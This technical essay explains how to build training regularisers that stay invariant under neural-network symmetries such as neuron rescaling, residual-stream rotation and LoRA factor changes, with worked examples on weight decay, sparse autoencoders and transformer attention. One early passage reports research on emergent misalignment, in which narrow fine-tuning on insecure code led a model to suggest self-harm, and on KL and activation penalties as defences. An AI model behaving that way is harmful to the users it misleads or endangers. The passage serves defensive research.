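# Designing regularisers that are invariant to scale, rotation and reparameterisation

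## What a regulariser measures and what a network can change without changing its behaviour

A regulariser is a term that a developer adds to a machine learning model's training objective to keep some measured quantity small. Weight decay, the most familiar regulariser, penalises the sum of the squares of a neural network's parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts. Training then lowers both the task error and the measured quantity. The developer hopes that lowering this quantity produces a better network, perhaps one that is simpler or has stayed close to a model that has performed well.

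Many different parameter settings give a network exactly the same function from inputs to outputs, but a measured quantity can take very different values at those settings. Training can then lower the quantity by moving from one setting to an equivalent one, without changing what the network does. An invariant regulariser has the same value at every setting the designer has recognised as equivalent, so training cannot lower it by moving between those settings.

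### The objective and the property behind it

Fine-tuning means taking a network that has already gone through its main training and training it further, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. With a regulariser, the quantity that fine-tuning minimises is

task loss(θ) + λ·M(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, the task loss is the error on the new data, M(θ) is the measurement, and λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how heavily the measurement counts. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives a typical case for language models. There M is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the next-word predictions of the model in training and those of a frozen reference copy. Setting the coefficient to zero gives back ordinary fine-tuning.

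M is almost never what the designer cares about. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow dataset makes a model harmful far outside it. For instance, a model trained on deliberately insecure code may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question. Two of the defences they tested have the form above. One penalises the KL divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning data, and the other penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, at every fifth layer. Both quantities measure how far the model has moved, so a developer has to argue separately that moving less means less misalignment.

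### One function, many parameter settings

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two parameters, a and b, and computes y = a·ReLU(bx), where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (6, 1) both have positive b and ab = 6, so both output 6x for every positive x and 0 for every other x. No test on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. But the sum of squared parameters is 4 + 9 = 13 for the first and 36 + 1 = 37 for the second, so weight decay would penalise the second nearly three times as much.

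The coincidence arises because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Multiplying b by c therefore multiplies the ReLU's output by c, and dividing a by c cancels the change exactly. Taking c = 1/3 turns (2, 3) into (6, 1). Each neuron in a larger ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings to a trained network, and the average change in its output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

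A symmetry is a transformation of the parameters that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) states this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x, where g·θ means the parameters after the transformation g. Symmetries form groups, which are collections of transformations where applying two in succession gives another member, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The rescalings above form a group because scaling by c and then by d is scaling by cd, scaling by 1 does nothing, and scaling by 1/c undoes scaling by c. The orbit of a parameter setting is the set of all settings the group can turn it into. For (2, 3), the orbit is the curve of all positive pairs with ab = 6. A measurement is invariant under a group if it has the same value everywhere on each orbit. Under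 rescaling, ab is invariant but a² + b² is not.

Zhao and colleagues also discuss looser symmetries, which preserve only the loss, or only the outputs on a particular batch of data. Moving along one of these may change the network's behaviour on other inputs, so only symmetries that meet the strict definition are guaranteed to leave its behaviour unchanged.

Rescaling is one of several symmetries that a network may have. Another is permutation, which swaps two hidden neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights and so only reorders a sum. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear example of rotation, in which the output is (w₁·w₂)x and w₁ and w₂ are vectors of weights. Rotating both vectors through the same angle leaves their inner product, and therefore the output, unchanged.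 With w₁ = (3, 0) and w₂ = (2, 0), the output is again 6x. Rotating both by 45 degrees leaves the sum of squares at 13 but raises the sum of absolute values from 5 to about 7.07. A claim of invariance should therefore name the group of transformations. In this example, weight decay is invariant to rotation but not to rescaling, and a penalty on absolute values is invariant to neither.

An orbit does not always contain every network that computes a given function. In the two-parameter example, (0, 3) and (5, 0) both output zero for all x, but no rescaling turns one into the other. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) connect such additional equivalences with inactive neurons and duplicate neurons.

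### Two meanings of reparameterisation

The literature uses the word "reparameterisation" for two different operations, and invariance under one does not imply invariance under the other. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, use it only for a change of coordinates, which changes the numbers that describe a network but not the network itself. For example, if we record the logarithms of a and b instead of a and b, the network (2, 3) is written as (0.69, 1.10). Weight normalisation is a common example, since it stores a list of weights as a length and a direction. A symmetry, by contrast, changes the parameters themselves within a single coordinate system, for example from (2, 3) to (6, 1). Terin nevertheless calls neuron rescaling a "reparametrization symmetry", and this usage is also common.

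A penalty can be invariant to a change of coordinates but not to rescaling, or the reverse. Suppose the penalty is a² + b², however a and b are stored. A program that stores their logarithms converts them back first and still gets 13 for (2, 3), but the rescaling symmetry that turns (2, 3) into (6, 1) raises the penalty to 37. Now suppose the penalty is the product of the two stored numbers. In the original coordinates, it is 6 for both networks. In logarithms, it is 0.76 for (2, 3) and 0 for (6, 1), so it is no longer invariant to rescaling.

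For someone designing a regulariser, the practical difference is that a developer chooses the coordinates before training starts, whereas the optimiser can change the position on an orbit at every step. A careless choice of coordinates makes numbers from two codebases incomparable. Coordinates also affect the path that training takes. At (6, 1), one small step of gradient descent on the task loss alone changes b six times as much as a, whereas in logarithmic coordinates both change by equal amounts. Kristiadi and colleagues trace such discrepancies to the metric, the rule for measuring distance between parameter settings, which practitioners usually leave unstated. If the metric is stated and converted along with everything else, idealised training with infinitely small steps follows the same path in both coordinate systems.

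### Invariance and separation

A measurement M must therefore give equivalent networks the same score (invariance), so that M(g·θ) = M(θ) for every symmetry g in the chosen group. It must also give different scores to networks that differ in the property of interest (separation), and if it is used as a penalty, the better network should have the lower score.

A measurement that ignores spurious differences can still miss real ones, as a third setting of the small network shows.

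| (a, b) | Output | a² + b² | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6x for positive x, otherwise 0 | 13 | 6 |
| (6, 1) | 6x for positive x, otherwise 0 | 37 | 6 |
| (−2, −3) | 6x for negative x, otherwise 0 | 13 | 6 |

The network (−2, −3) outputs zero exactly where the others respond. If the designer cares about which inputs produce a response, the product ab is useless, even though it is invariant under rescaling. In the extreme case, a measurement that equals 7 for every network is invariant under every symmetry but carries no information. Invariance only requires M to take the same value on networks within one orbit. Networks that behave differently lie on different orbits, and invariance does not constrain how their values of M compare.

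The same thing happens at full scale. A KL penalty depends on the parameters only through the model's outputs, so every symmetry leaves it unchanged. Kaczér and colleagues found it quite effective against emergent misalignment, but it did poorly when they fine-tuned on a harmless synthetic arithmetic task whose correct answers differed from what the original model tended to produce. They describe the KL term as "agnostic to the type of behavior change". It detects whether a model's behaviour has changed, but they wanted to detect whether the change was harmful.

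Invariance is also worth requiring only when the property being measured is constant along the orbit. Suppose we want to measure how much small errors in the stored weights change a network's output. Adding 0.1 to each parameter changes the product from 6 to 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51 for (2, 3), and to 6.1 × 1.1 = 6.71 for (6, 1). The two networks differ in their sensitivity to these errors, and an invariant measure would not detect the difference.

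### Why training finds the loophole

If a regulariser is not invariant, gradient descent can lower the penalty without changing the function the network computes. Each step moves the parameters a short way in the direction in which the objective falls fastest, whether the fall comes from changing the function or from moving along an orbit.

Suppose the task loss is ½(ab − 6)², so the slope ab that best fits the data is 6, and write r for the error ab − 6. The gradient of the loss is (rb, ra). The direction along the orbit is (−a, b), because a shrinks in the same proportion as b grows. The derivative of the loss in that direction is the inner product −rab + rab = 0. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) proves this for every smooth symmetry of the loss. The loss is constant along the orbit, so its derivative in that direction is zero and its gradient is perpendicular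 to the orbit. This also holds for each random batch of data, so sampling noise does not push the parameters along the orbit either.

The gradient of a² + b² is (2a, 2b), and its slope along the orbit is 2b² − 2a², which is −70 at (6, 1). The task loss is flat along the orbit, so nothing opposes the penalty as it moves the weights towards a = b. Lowering λ mainly slows this movement, since with infinitely small steps a² − b² shrinks in proportion to e^(−4λt), where t is training time. In directions that change the function, the task loss opposes the penalty, and λ determines the balance between them. With λ = 0.01, training from (6, 1) ends at a = b with ab = 5.98. The sum of squares falls from 37 to 11.96, while the slope of the function changes by only a third of one per cent. Moving along the orbit alone could have achieved nearly all of this drop, because the sum of squares there can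 go as low as 12.

Large networks show the same drift. Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image classifier, with several strengths of weight decay and tracked the difference between the squared weight norms of adjacent layers. Their equations closely matched the measured curves, and when weight decay was strong enough, the difference decayed exponentially towards zero.

Training on the task loss keeps a² − b² constant only if the steps are infinitely small, even though the loss is exactly flat along an orbit. In the example, a step of size η on the task loss alone multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², because the first-order terms in η cancel but a second-order term remains. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies training at a learning rate so high that the parameters oscillate around their path. In its two-weight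 model, which has the same task loss as the example, the imbalance shrinks for as long as the oscillation lasts and then usually stays at a nonzero value. This drift acts in the same direction as weight decay, but it would oppose a penalty on b² alone, because from (6, 1) that penalty falls as the two weights grow more unequal.

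## What a penalty ends up penalising when it is not invariant

In the two-parameter example, weight decay moved the network from (6, 1) to a = b with ab = 5.98. A short calculation predicts this endpoint without simulating training. The same calculation gives the effect of other non-invariant penalties, including some that have no effect.

### The lowest value on each orbit

For a measurement M and a group of symmetries, the orbit infimum M*(θ) is the lowest value that M can approach on the orbit of θ:

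M*(θ) = inf over g of M(g·θ)

The term is "infimum" and not "minimum" because M may come as close as we like to this value without ever reaching it.

Suppose training can move freely along orbits. Minimising the task loss plus λM then splits into two steps: picking an orbit, and picking a point on it. The task loss is the same everywhere on an orbit, so the second step affects only the penalty and can bring it down to M*. The first step is then a minimisation of

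task loss(θ) + λ·M*(θ)

Since θ and g·θ lie on the same orbit, they have the same infimum, so M* is invariant even when M is not. If M is already invariant, M* equals M.

For weight decay on two weights, rescaling turns (a, b) into (ca, b/c), and

(ca)² + (b/c)² = (c|a| − |b|/c)² + 2|ab|

The squared term on the right cannot be negative and is zero when c² = |b|/|a|, so the infimum is 2|ab|, which is 12 for (6, 1). With s as the slope ab, the objective becomes ½(s − 6)² + 2λ|s|. For small λ its minimum is at s = 6 − 2λ, which is 5.98 when λ = 0.01.

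Ongie and Parhi (2026) treat the general case in *Representation Costs in Data Science*. They define a function's representation cost as the infimum of the penalty over all parameter settings that compute that function. Minimising over parameters with the original penalty gives the same lowest value as minimising over functions with the representation cost, and any minimiser of the first problem computes a minimiser of the second.

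The representation cost can be lower than the orbit infimum, because parameter settings on different orbits may give the same function. For example, a network whose two hidden neurons contribute 6·ReLU(x) and −6·ReLU(x) outputs zero, but rescaling alone cannot bring the sum of squares of its four weights below 24. Setting all four weights to zero gives the same function and reduces the sum to zero.

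### An L1 penalty that rescaling can empty

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model, in order to break each activation vector into a few parts that a person might recognise. Its encoder turns a vector x into a long list of feature activations, most of which should be zero. Feature i has the activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b₀) + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a row of encoder weights, bᵢ is the feature's bias and b₀ is a shared offset. The decoder then rebuilds x as b₀ plus the sum of fᵢdᵢ, where the decoder column dᵢ is the direction that belongs to the feature. The usual training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the fᵢ. This sum is an L1 penalty, a penalty on absolute values, and its purpose is to make few features active at once.

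Suppose we multiply one feature's encoder row and bias by c and divide its decoder column by c. A feature with activation 4 and a column of length 1 contributes a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction. At c = 0.1, the activation is 0.4 and the column has length 10, so the contribution is the same, but the L1 penalty has fallen from 4 to 0.4. At c = 0.01, the penalty is 0.04. The same features are active on the same inputs, so the autoencoder is no sparser.

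The orbit infimum M* is zero for every autoencoder, so λ·M* is zero whatever the value of λ. Making c ten times smaller undoes a tenfold increase in λ. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out this loophole and close it in the then-standard way, by holding every decoder column at length 1 throughout training. This constraint is a simple case of gauge fixing, and it forces c to be 1.

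The other fix changes the penalty and leaves the column lengths unconstrained. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the sparsity term is the sum of fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, each activation times the length of its column. Rescaling multiplies the first factor by c and divides the second by c, so the term is invariant. Anthropic's interpretability team believed this was the most important change to their training method since their earlier work with unit-length columns.

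The two repairs give the same score to the same autoencoder. Anthropic's team convert a trained model to unit length by multiplying each encoder row and bias by ‖dᵢ‖ and dividing the decoder column dᵢ by it, after which fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ equals fᵢ. The repairs can differ only in how training proceeds. With the weighted penalty, raising λ from 2 to 10 in a one-layer language model cut the average number of active features from about 100 to 20 and increased the normalised reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13.

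Neither repair makes L1 a good measure of sparsity. Suppose the ideal activation for a unit-length column is 4. Minimising (m − 4)² + λm over the activation m gives m = 4 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the activation is 3.5. This underestimate, known as shrinkage, changes the reconstruction, which movement along an orbit does not, so an invariant penalty would not remove it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduced shrinkage by penalising only the part of the encoder that decides which features are active and using a separate, unpenalised part to estimate their size. Their reconstructions had about the right length, whereas those of ordinary sparse autoencoders were too short, especially at larger λ.

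### Weight decay in front of a normalisation layer

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of each output over a batch of data and divides by its standard deviation. If w is the vector of weights that feeds such a layer, multiplying w by a positive number α multiplies both the output and its standard deviation by α, so the division cancels the change. The penalty ‖w‖² can therefore shrink towards zero without changing the function, so its orbit infimum is zero, as with the autoencoder.

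van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that weight decay on such weights does nothing to make the learned function simpler. But it does change how fast the function is learned. Since L(αw) = L(w), the gradient at αw is the gradient at w divided by α, so smaller weights have larger gradients. Write w as ρu, where ρ is its length and u is a vector of length 1. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves w by η/ρ times the gradient at u. Dividing by ρ again shows that the direction u, which is all that the function depends on, moves by

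(η/ρ²) × the gradient at u

The effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², so halving the weights quadruples it. For Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

Weight decay does not normally drive ‖w‖ to zero, because the task loss pushes the other way. The gradient is perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras every step makes w slightly longer. Decay shortens w by a constant fraction, and the shorter w is, the larger its gradient and the more each step lengthens it. In van Laarhoven's simple model of the noise, the two effects balance when ‖w‖ is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ. Substituting this into η/‖w‖² gives an effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). (His paper prints √(η/λ), apparently a slip, since it would contradict his own finding that the best η is proportional to 1/λ.)

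Van Laarhoven tested the argument on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalisation. The best learning rate did fall in proportion to 1/λ for ordinary gradient descent and to 1/√λ for Adam. He then reset the weights to length 1 after every update, which removes the influence of decay on their length. With this change, λ had almost no effect on the test error, except at very large values.

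Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, named the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. Their experiments suggest that a network with batch normalisation eventually settles into a distribution of functions that depends only on this product, after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). They also trained a 32-layer image classifier on 1,000 images, computing each gradient from all of them to avoid sampling noise. The network reached perfect training accuracy but could not stay there. Near zero loss the gradients were tiny, so weight decay kept shrinking the weights towards zero until the effective learning rate was so high that the loss jumped back up.

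Recent work on language models mostly treats weight decay as a way to control training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that modern training sets have far more data points than the model has weights, which makes overfitting unlikely. It proposes multiplying the decay coefficient by η/η_max, the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak. In the balance above, the length of the weights depends on η/λ, so lowering λ in proportion to η keeps that length steady as the learning rate falls. According to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), besides raising the effective learning rate, decay steers the layers towards an equilibrium in which they are better matched to one another.

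Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are only approximately invariant to the scale of these weights, but the side effect still appears in them. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) compares five ways of normalising a transformer, and in all five, stronger weight decay led to more frequent spikes in the loss.

*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) reports that the public code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs on whether to decay scale vectors, the learned multipliers that a normalisation layer applies to its outputs. This default setting can determine whether the penalty is empty. When a matrix W comes directly after the layer, multiplying one entry of the scale vector by c and dividing the matching column of W by c leaves the network's output unchanged. If only W is decayed, the orbit infimum is zero, because the scale vector can grow as W shrinks. If both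 are decayed, the infimum for each entry γ and its column w is 2|γ|‖w‖, as in the two-weight example.

### Penalties that turn into different penalties

Weight decay on two weights that multiply each other acts as an L1 penalty on their product, so it can make the product exactly zero. The developer wrote down a sum of squares, but its infimum for a given slope s = ab is 2|s|. With the penalty 2λ|s|, the fitted slope is 6 − 2λ until λ reaches 3, and zero from then on. Penalising the slope directly with λs² would instead give s = 6/(1 + 2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

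The same holds for a whole hidden neuron in a ReLU network. If w is the vector of its incoming weights and v that of its outgoing weights, then

min over c of ‖cw‖² + ‖v/c‖² = 2‖w‖‖v‖

Adding this up over the neurons gives a form of the path norm, so called because it multiplies the weights along each path through the network. Here too a strong enough penalty removes whole neurons.

The induced penalty also depends on whether biases are penalised, because rescaling a neuron multiplies its bias by c along with its incoming weights. Consider a neuron v·ReLU(wx + b) with a single input x. If decay applies only to the weights, the induced penalty is 2|v||w|. If it also applies to the bias, the penalty is 2|v|√(w² + b²). The neuron's output bends at x₀ = −b/w, so penalising the bias multiplies the penalty by √(1 + x₀²), and a bend at x = 3 is penalised about 3.2 times as much as an identical bend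 at zero. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) proves the corresponding result for entire functions of one input. With penalised biases, the representation cost weights the function's second derivative by √(1 + x²).

Fine-tuning often involves a product of two matrices. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only an added term BA, where B has a small number r of columns and A has r rows. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged. These transformations form a much larger group than the rescalings, for which G is diagonal.

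To find the infimum of ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, we need the singular values of BA. These are the factors s₁, s₂, … by which the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the number that are not zero is the rank. The singular value decomposition writes BA as USVᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of S. The choice B = U√S and A = √S·Vᵀ gives both factors a squared norm equal to the sum of the singular values, for a total of twice that sum. No choice does better. The sum is the trace of UᵀBAV, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖B‖‖A‖, and this is at most half of ‖B‖² + ‖A‖². The infimum is therefore

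2(s₁ + s₂ + …) = 2‖BA‖∗

where ‖BA‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

Suppose one update has singular values 5 and 0, and another has 3 and 4. Both have a sum of squared entries of 25, but their induced penalties are 10 and 14, so decay on the factors favours the lower-rank update. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) states that weight decay on LoRA's factors A and B is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on the update, with the rank limited to r. Because the update is the difference from the pretrained weights W₀, this penalises distance from the pretrained model, whereas ordinary decay on a full weight matrix pulls the matrix towards zero.

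In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) found the same effect occurring unintentionally in transformers. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions in a text, multiplies its key matrix by its query matrix, and its value matrix by an output projection. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that every local minimum of the loss with decay on two factors is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, given the same limit on the product's rank. In a linear network with suitably standardised inputs, this penalty removes every singular value of the target below λ and reduces the others by λ. If a single matrix replaced the product, decay on it would scale down all the singular values and leave the rank unchanged.

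They then trained vision and language models and found that decay substantially lowered the rank of both attention products. This could hurt language models' performance, and setting the decay for attention layers separately from the other layers helped. Few developers who choose a decay coefficient of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3 and LLaMA, are likely to be thinking about the rank of an attention product. A developer who wants low rank can use a penalty designed to produce it. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies a nuclear-norm penalty directly to each weight matrix, and at equal validation loss its LLaMA models of 124 to 500 million parameters compressed better than models trained with ordinary decay.

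The induced penalty also changes with depth. If L numbers multiply to s, the lowest sum of their squares is L·|s|^(2/L). For a product of L sufficiently wide matrices, the lowest sum of squared entries is L times the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With two factors, singular values of 1 and 1 have the same penalty as 2 and 0. With three factors, the penalty is 6 for 1 and 1 but about 4.8 for 2 and 0, so the preference for low rank is stronger. Ongie and Parhi find a related dependence on depth in ReLU networks. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) found that linear networks lose rank as the decay gets stronger, with each singular direction disappearing at its own threshold. Its singular value falls smoothly to zero in networks with one hidden layer but jumps to zero in deeper ones.

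### When training stops short of the infimum

All of this assumes that training gets close to the infimum, which a short fine-tuning run may not do. If each step of decay multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ, then at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps remove only 2 per cent of the imbalance a² − b², and halving it takes about 35,000 steps. Until the factors are balanced, the penalty still partly penalises the imbalance. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the gap between the two losses closes exponentially, at a rate that depends on λ, if the steps are infinitely small and the factors stay bounded. In Van Laarhoven's experiments, the weights matched the predicted lengths only at settings where training had time to converge.

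Some effect can appear within a few hundred iterations. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 with LoRA on a small Shakespeare dataset for 500 iterations. Larger decay coefficients gave a lower ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which indicates that the updates were concentrated in fewer directions. The theory predicts this decrease, but the ratio alone does not show how close the factors had come to balance.

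Another term in the objective can also move the infimum. Suppose a developer forgets to constrain the columns of a sparse autoencoder but applies weight decay to the decoder, with coefficient μ. For a feature with activation m and a column of length 1, and with λ = 1, the two penalties after rescaling add up to

cm + μ/c²

This no longer goes to zero as c shrinks, because the column grows. The lowest value is 1.5·(2μ)^(1/3)·m^(2/3). For m = 4 and μ = 0.001, that is about 0.48, reached at c ≈ 0.08. The L1 penalty has some effect again, but it now grows with the two-thirds power of the activation, which is unintended.

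Repairing one penalty may change what another penalises. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds an L2 penalty to both the encoder and the decoder weights of autoencoders whose decoder columns have length 1. The fixed length makes the decoder's share of the penalty constant, so in practice the penalty affects only the encoder. On activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, the proportion of live features that recurred across three random seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. At one setting, however, roughly 90 per cent of all features had died, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from having fewer features left.

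## Which symmetries to expect in a network being fine-tuned

The lowest value a penalty can approach depends on the group of symmetries, so a designer has to know which symmetries the network really has. In a transformer, they differ between components.

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in an embedding matrix. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer normalises the stream, reads it through one or more matrices (the readers) and adds its result through another matrix (a writer). The embedding matrix is also a writer. The last reader, the unembedding matrix, turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

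### Feed-forward layers

A plain feed-forward layer, W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, has the rescaling and permutation symmetries described earlier. Permuting its hidden neurons leaves weight decay unchanged but changes the squared distance from the pretrained weights, a common fine-tuning penalty.

Permutations are discrete, so gradient descent cannot move from one ordering to another in small steps. They matter mostly for comparing separately trained networks. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used permutations and most of the other symmetries described here to align pairs of language models before averaging their weights. For models with 160 million parameters, the loss then barely rose along the straight line between the two sets of aligned weights.

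Rescaling is a continuous symmetry, and training can move the weights along its orbits even without a penalty. Fine-tuning usually uses Adam, which divides each coordinate of the update by the size of that coordinate's gradient. Near (6, 1) in the two-weight example, the gradient of the task loss is proportional to (1, 6), which is perpendicular to the orbit direction (−6, 1). Adam's first step is roughly proportional to (1, 1), which has a component along the orbit. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) traces this drift to the coordinate-wise division, which respects a symmetry only if the symmetry merely permutes coordinates.

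Other activation functions allow fewer symmetries. Zhao and colleagues note that with tanh, the only symmetry for each neuron is flipping the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights together. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, allow neither rescaling nor sign flips, so only permutation remains.

Many recent language models use a gated layer called SwiGLU. Its hidden neuron j has the activation

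hⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ·x)·(uⱼ·x)

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), gⱼ holds the gate weights and uⱼ the weights of the up-projection. The neuron adds hⱼdⱼ to the output, where dⱼ is a column of the down-projection. Multiplying uⱼ by any nonzero c and dividing dⱼ by c leaves this contribution unchanged, because (c·hⱼ)(dⱼ/c) = hⱼdⱼ. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations, however, changes by a factor of |c|. If the up-projection has a bias, it scales along with uⱼ. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out a further effect, which matters to anyone who ranks weights by the size of their gradients: the gradient for uⱼ is divided by c, and the gradient for dⱼ is multiplied by c.

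The gate takes no part in this exchange, so the derivation in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) leaves its weights and bias fixed. Doubling the gate's input from 1 to 2 raises SiLU from 0.73 to 1.76, not to 1.46, and the ratio varies with the input, so no fixed change to uⱼ or dⱼ can compensate. With a ReLU gate, according to *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026), gate and up-projection could still trade scale. Weight decay on a SwiGLU neuron therefore has the infimum

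‖gⱼ‖² + 2‖uⱼ‖‖dⱼ‖

The gate keeps its ordinary squared penalty, while the other two factors get the product penalty that both layers of a ReLU network have.

### Normalisation and the residual stream

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation layer in recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. As with the scale vectors discussed earlier, a gain can grow while the next matrix shrinks, leaving the output unchanged. In a transformer, though, one gain vector usually scales the input to several matrices, such as the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer. Multiplying entry i of the gain by c then preserves the output only if column i of every one of those matrices is divided by c.

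In van Laarhoven's image classifier, the weights before a normalisation layer could shrink without other weights having to compensate. A transformer normalises the residual stream, which is the sum of many components' outputs, so shrinking one component's output weights changes its share of the sum. But if the output weights of every component grow by the same positive factor g, the whole stream grows by g, and RMSNorm(gx) = RMSNorm(x), apart from a small constant that implementations add to the divisor. This rescaling changes the weight decay penalty and any penalty on the size of the stream.

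The stream can also be rotated without changing the network's output. Let G be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), and replace every writer W by GW and every reader W by WGᵀ. The stream changes from x to Gx, which has the same length, so RMSNorm without a gain returns G times its old output. Each reader then cancels the rotation, because (WGᵀ)(Gx) = Wx. Any gains have to be moved into the readers first, because scaling individual entries does not commute with rotation. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but Li and Shen convert it to RMSNorm by building the subtraction into the writers, after which the same rotations apply.

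Many smaller models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which removes some of the scale and rotation symmetries. Multiplying the embedding by g also multiplies the logits by g. The final normalisation layer's gain can't be folded into the unembedding without changing the embedding too, so unless some of the gain's entries are equal in size, the only rotations left are those that reorder or flip the axes.

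François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward manifest relationality in transformers via symmetry reduction*, classify this rotation as a change in how a model represents tokens, not as redundancy in its parameters. This classification fits a single block whose input vectors rotate along with the weights. In a full model, the embedding matrix produces those vectors, so the rotation changes stored parameters and training can move the parameters along it.

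### Why an L1 penalty behaves differently in the stream and in the hidden layer

The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has an L1 norm of 1. An orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ½ or −½ can turn it into (½, ½, ½, ½), which also has length 1 but has an L1 norm of 2. The L1 norm of a unit vector with d entries can be anywhere from 1 to √d, so in a stream of width 4,096 it can vary by a factor of 64.

The same rotation applies to every token's vector, so training cannot align all of them with the axes. It can still rotate the most common directions towards the axes, which lowers the average L1 norm without changing the network's function. A developer who adds an L1 penalty to get fewer active features may instead get axes that are better aligned with the common directions.

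The hidden layer of a feed-forward network does not allow such rotations, because its activation function acts on each entry separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The next matrix can undo the rotation, but it cannot replace the clipping that ReLU would have done without it. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) makes the same distinction for SwiGLU, whose hidden neurons can be permuted but not rotated.

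RMSNorm is also nonlinear, but it multiplies the vector by a single number that depends only on the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating the vector before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating it after. An L1 penalty on the residual stream therefore has to be made invariant to both rotation and rescaling, while one on hidden neurons only has to be made invariant to rescaling.

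### Attention heads

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x for every token, all with d_h entries. The inner product of one token's query with another's key is the score that determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. An output matrix W_O then maps the weighted sum of values to the residual stream. The layer sums the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change the result.

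For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by MW_Q and W_K by M⁻ᵀW_K (the inverse transpose of M times W_K) preserves every score:

(Mq)·(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = q·k

For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (4, 1) have a score of 6. If M multiplies the first entry of q by 10, the first entry of k is divided by 10, so the vectors become (10, 2) and (0.4, 1) and the score is still 6. Values have a similar symmetry. For any invertible N, replacing W_V by NW_V and W_O by W_O N⁻¹ leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. These transformations can change the norms of the individual matrices and the lengths of queries, keys and values.

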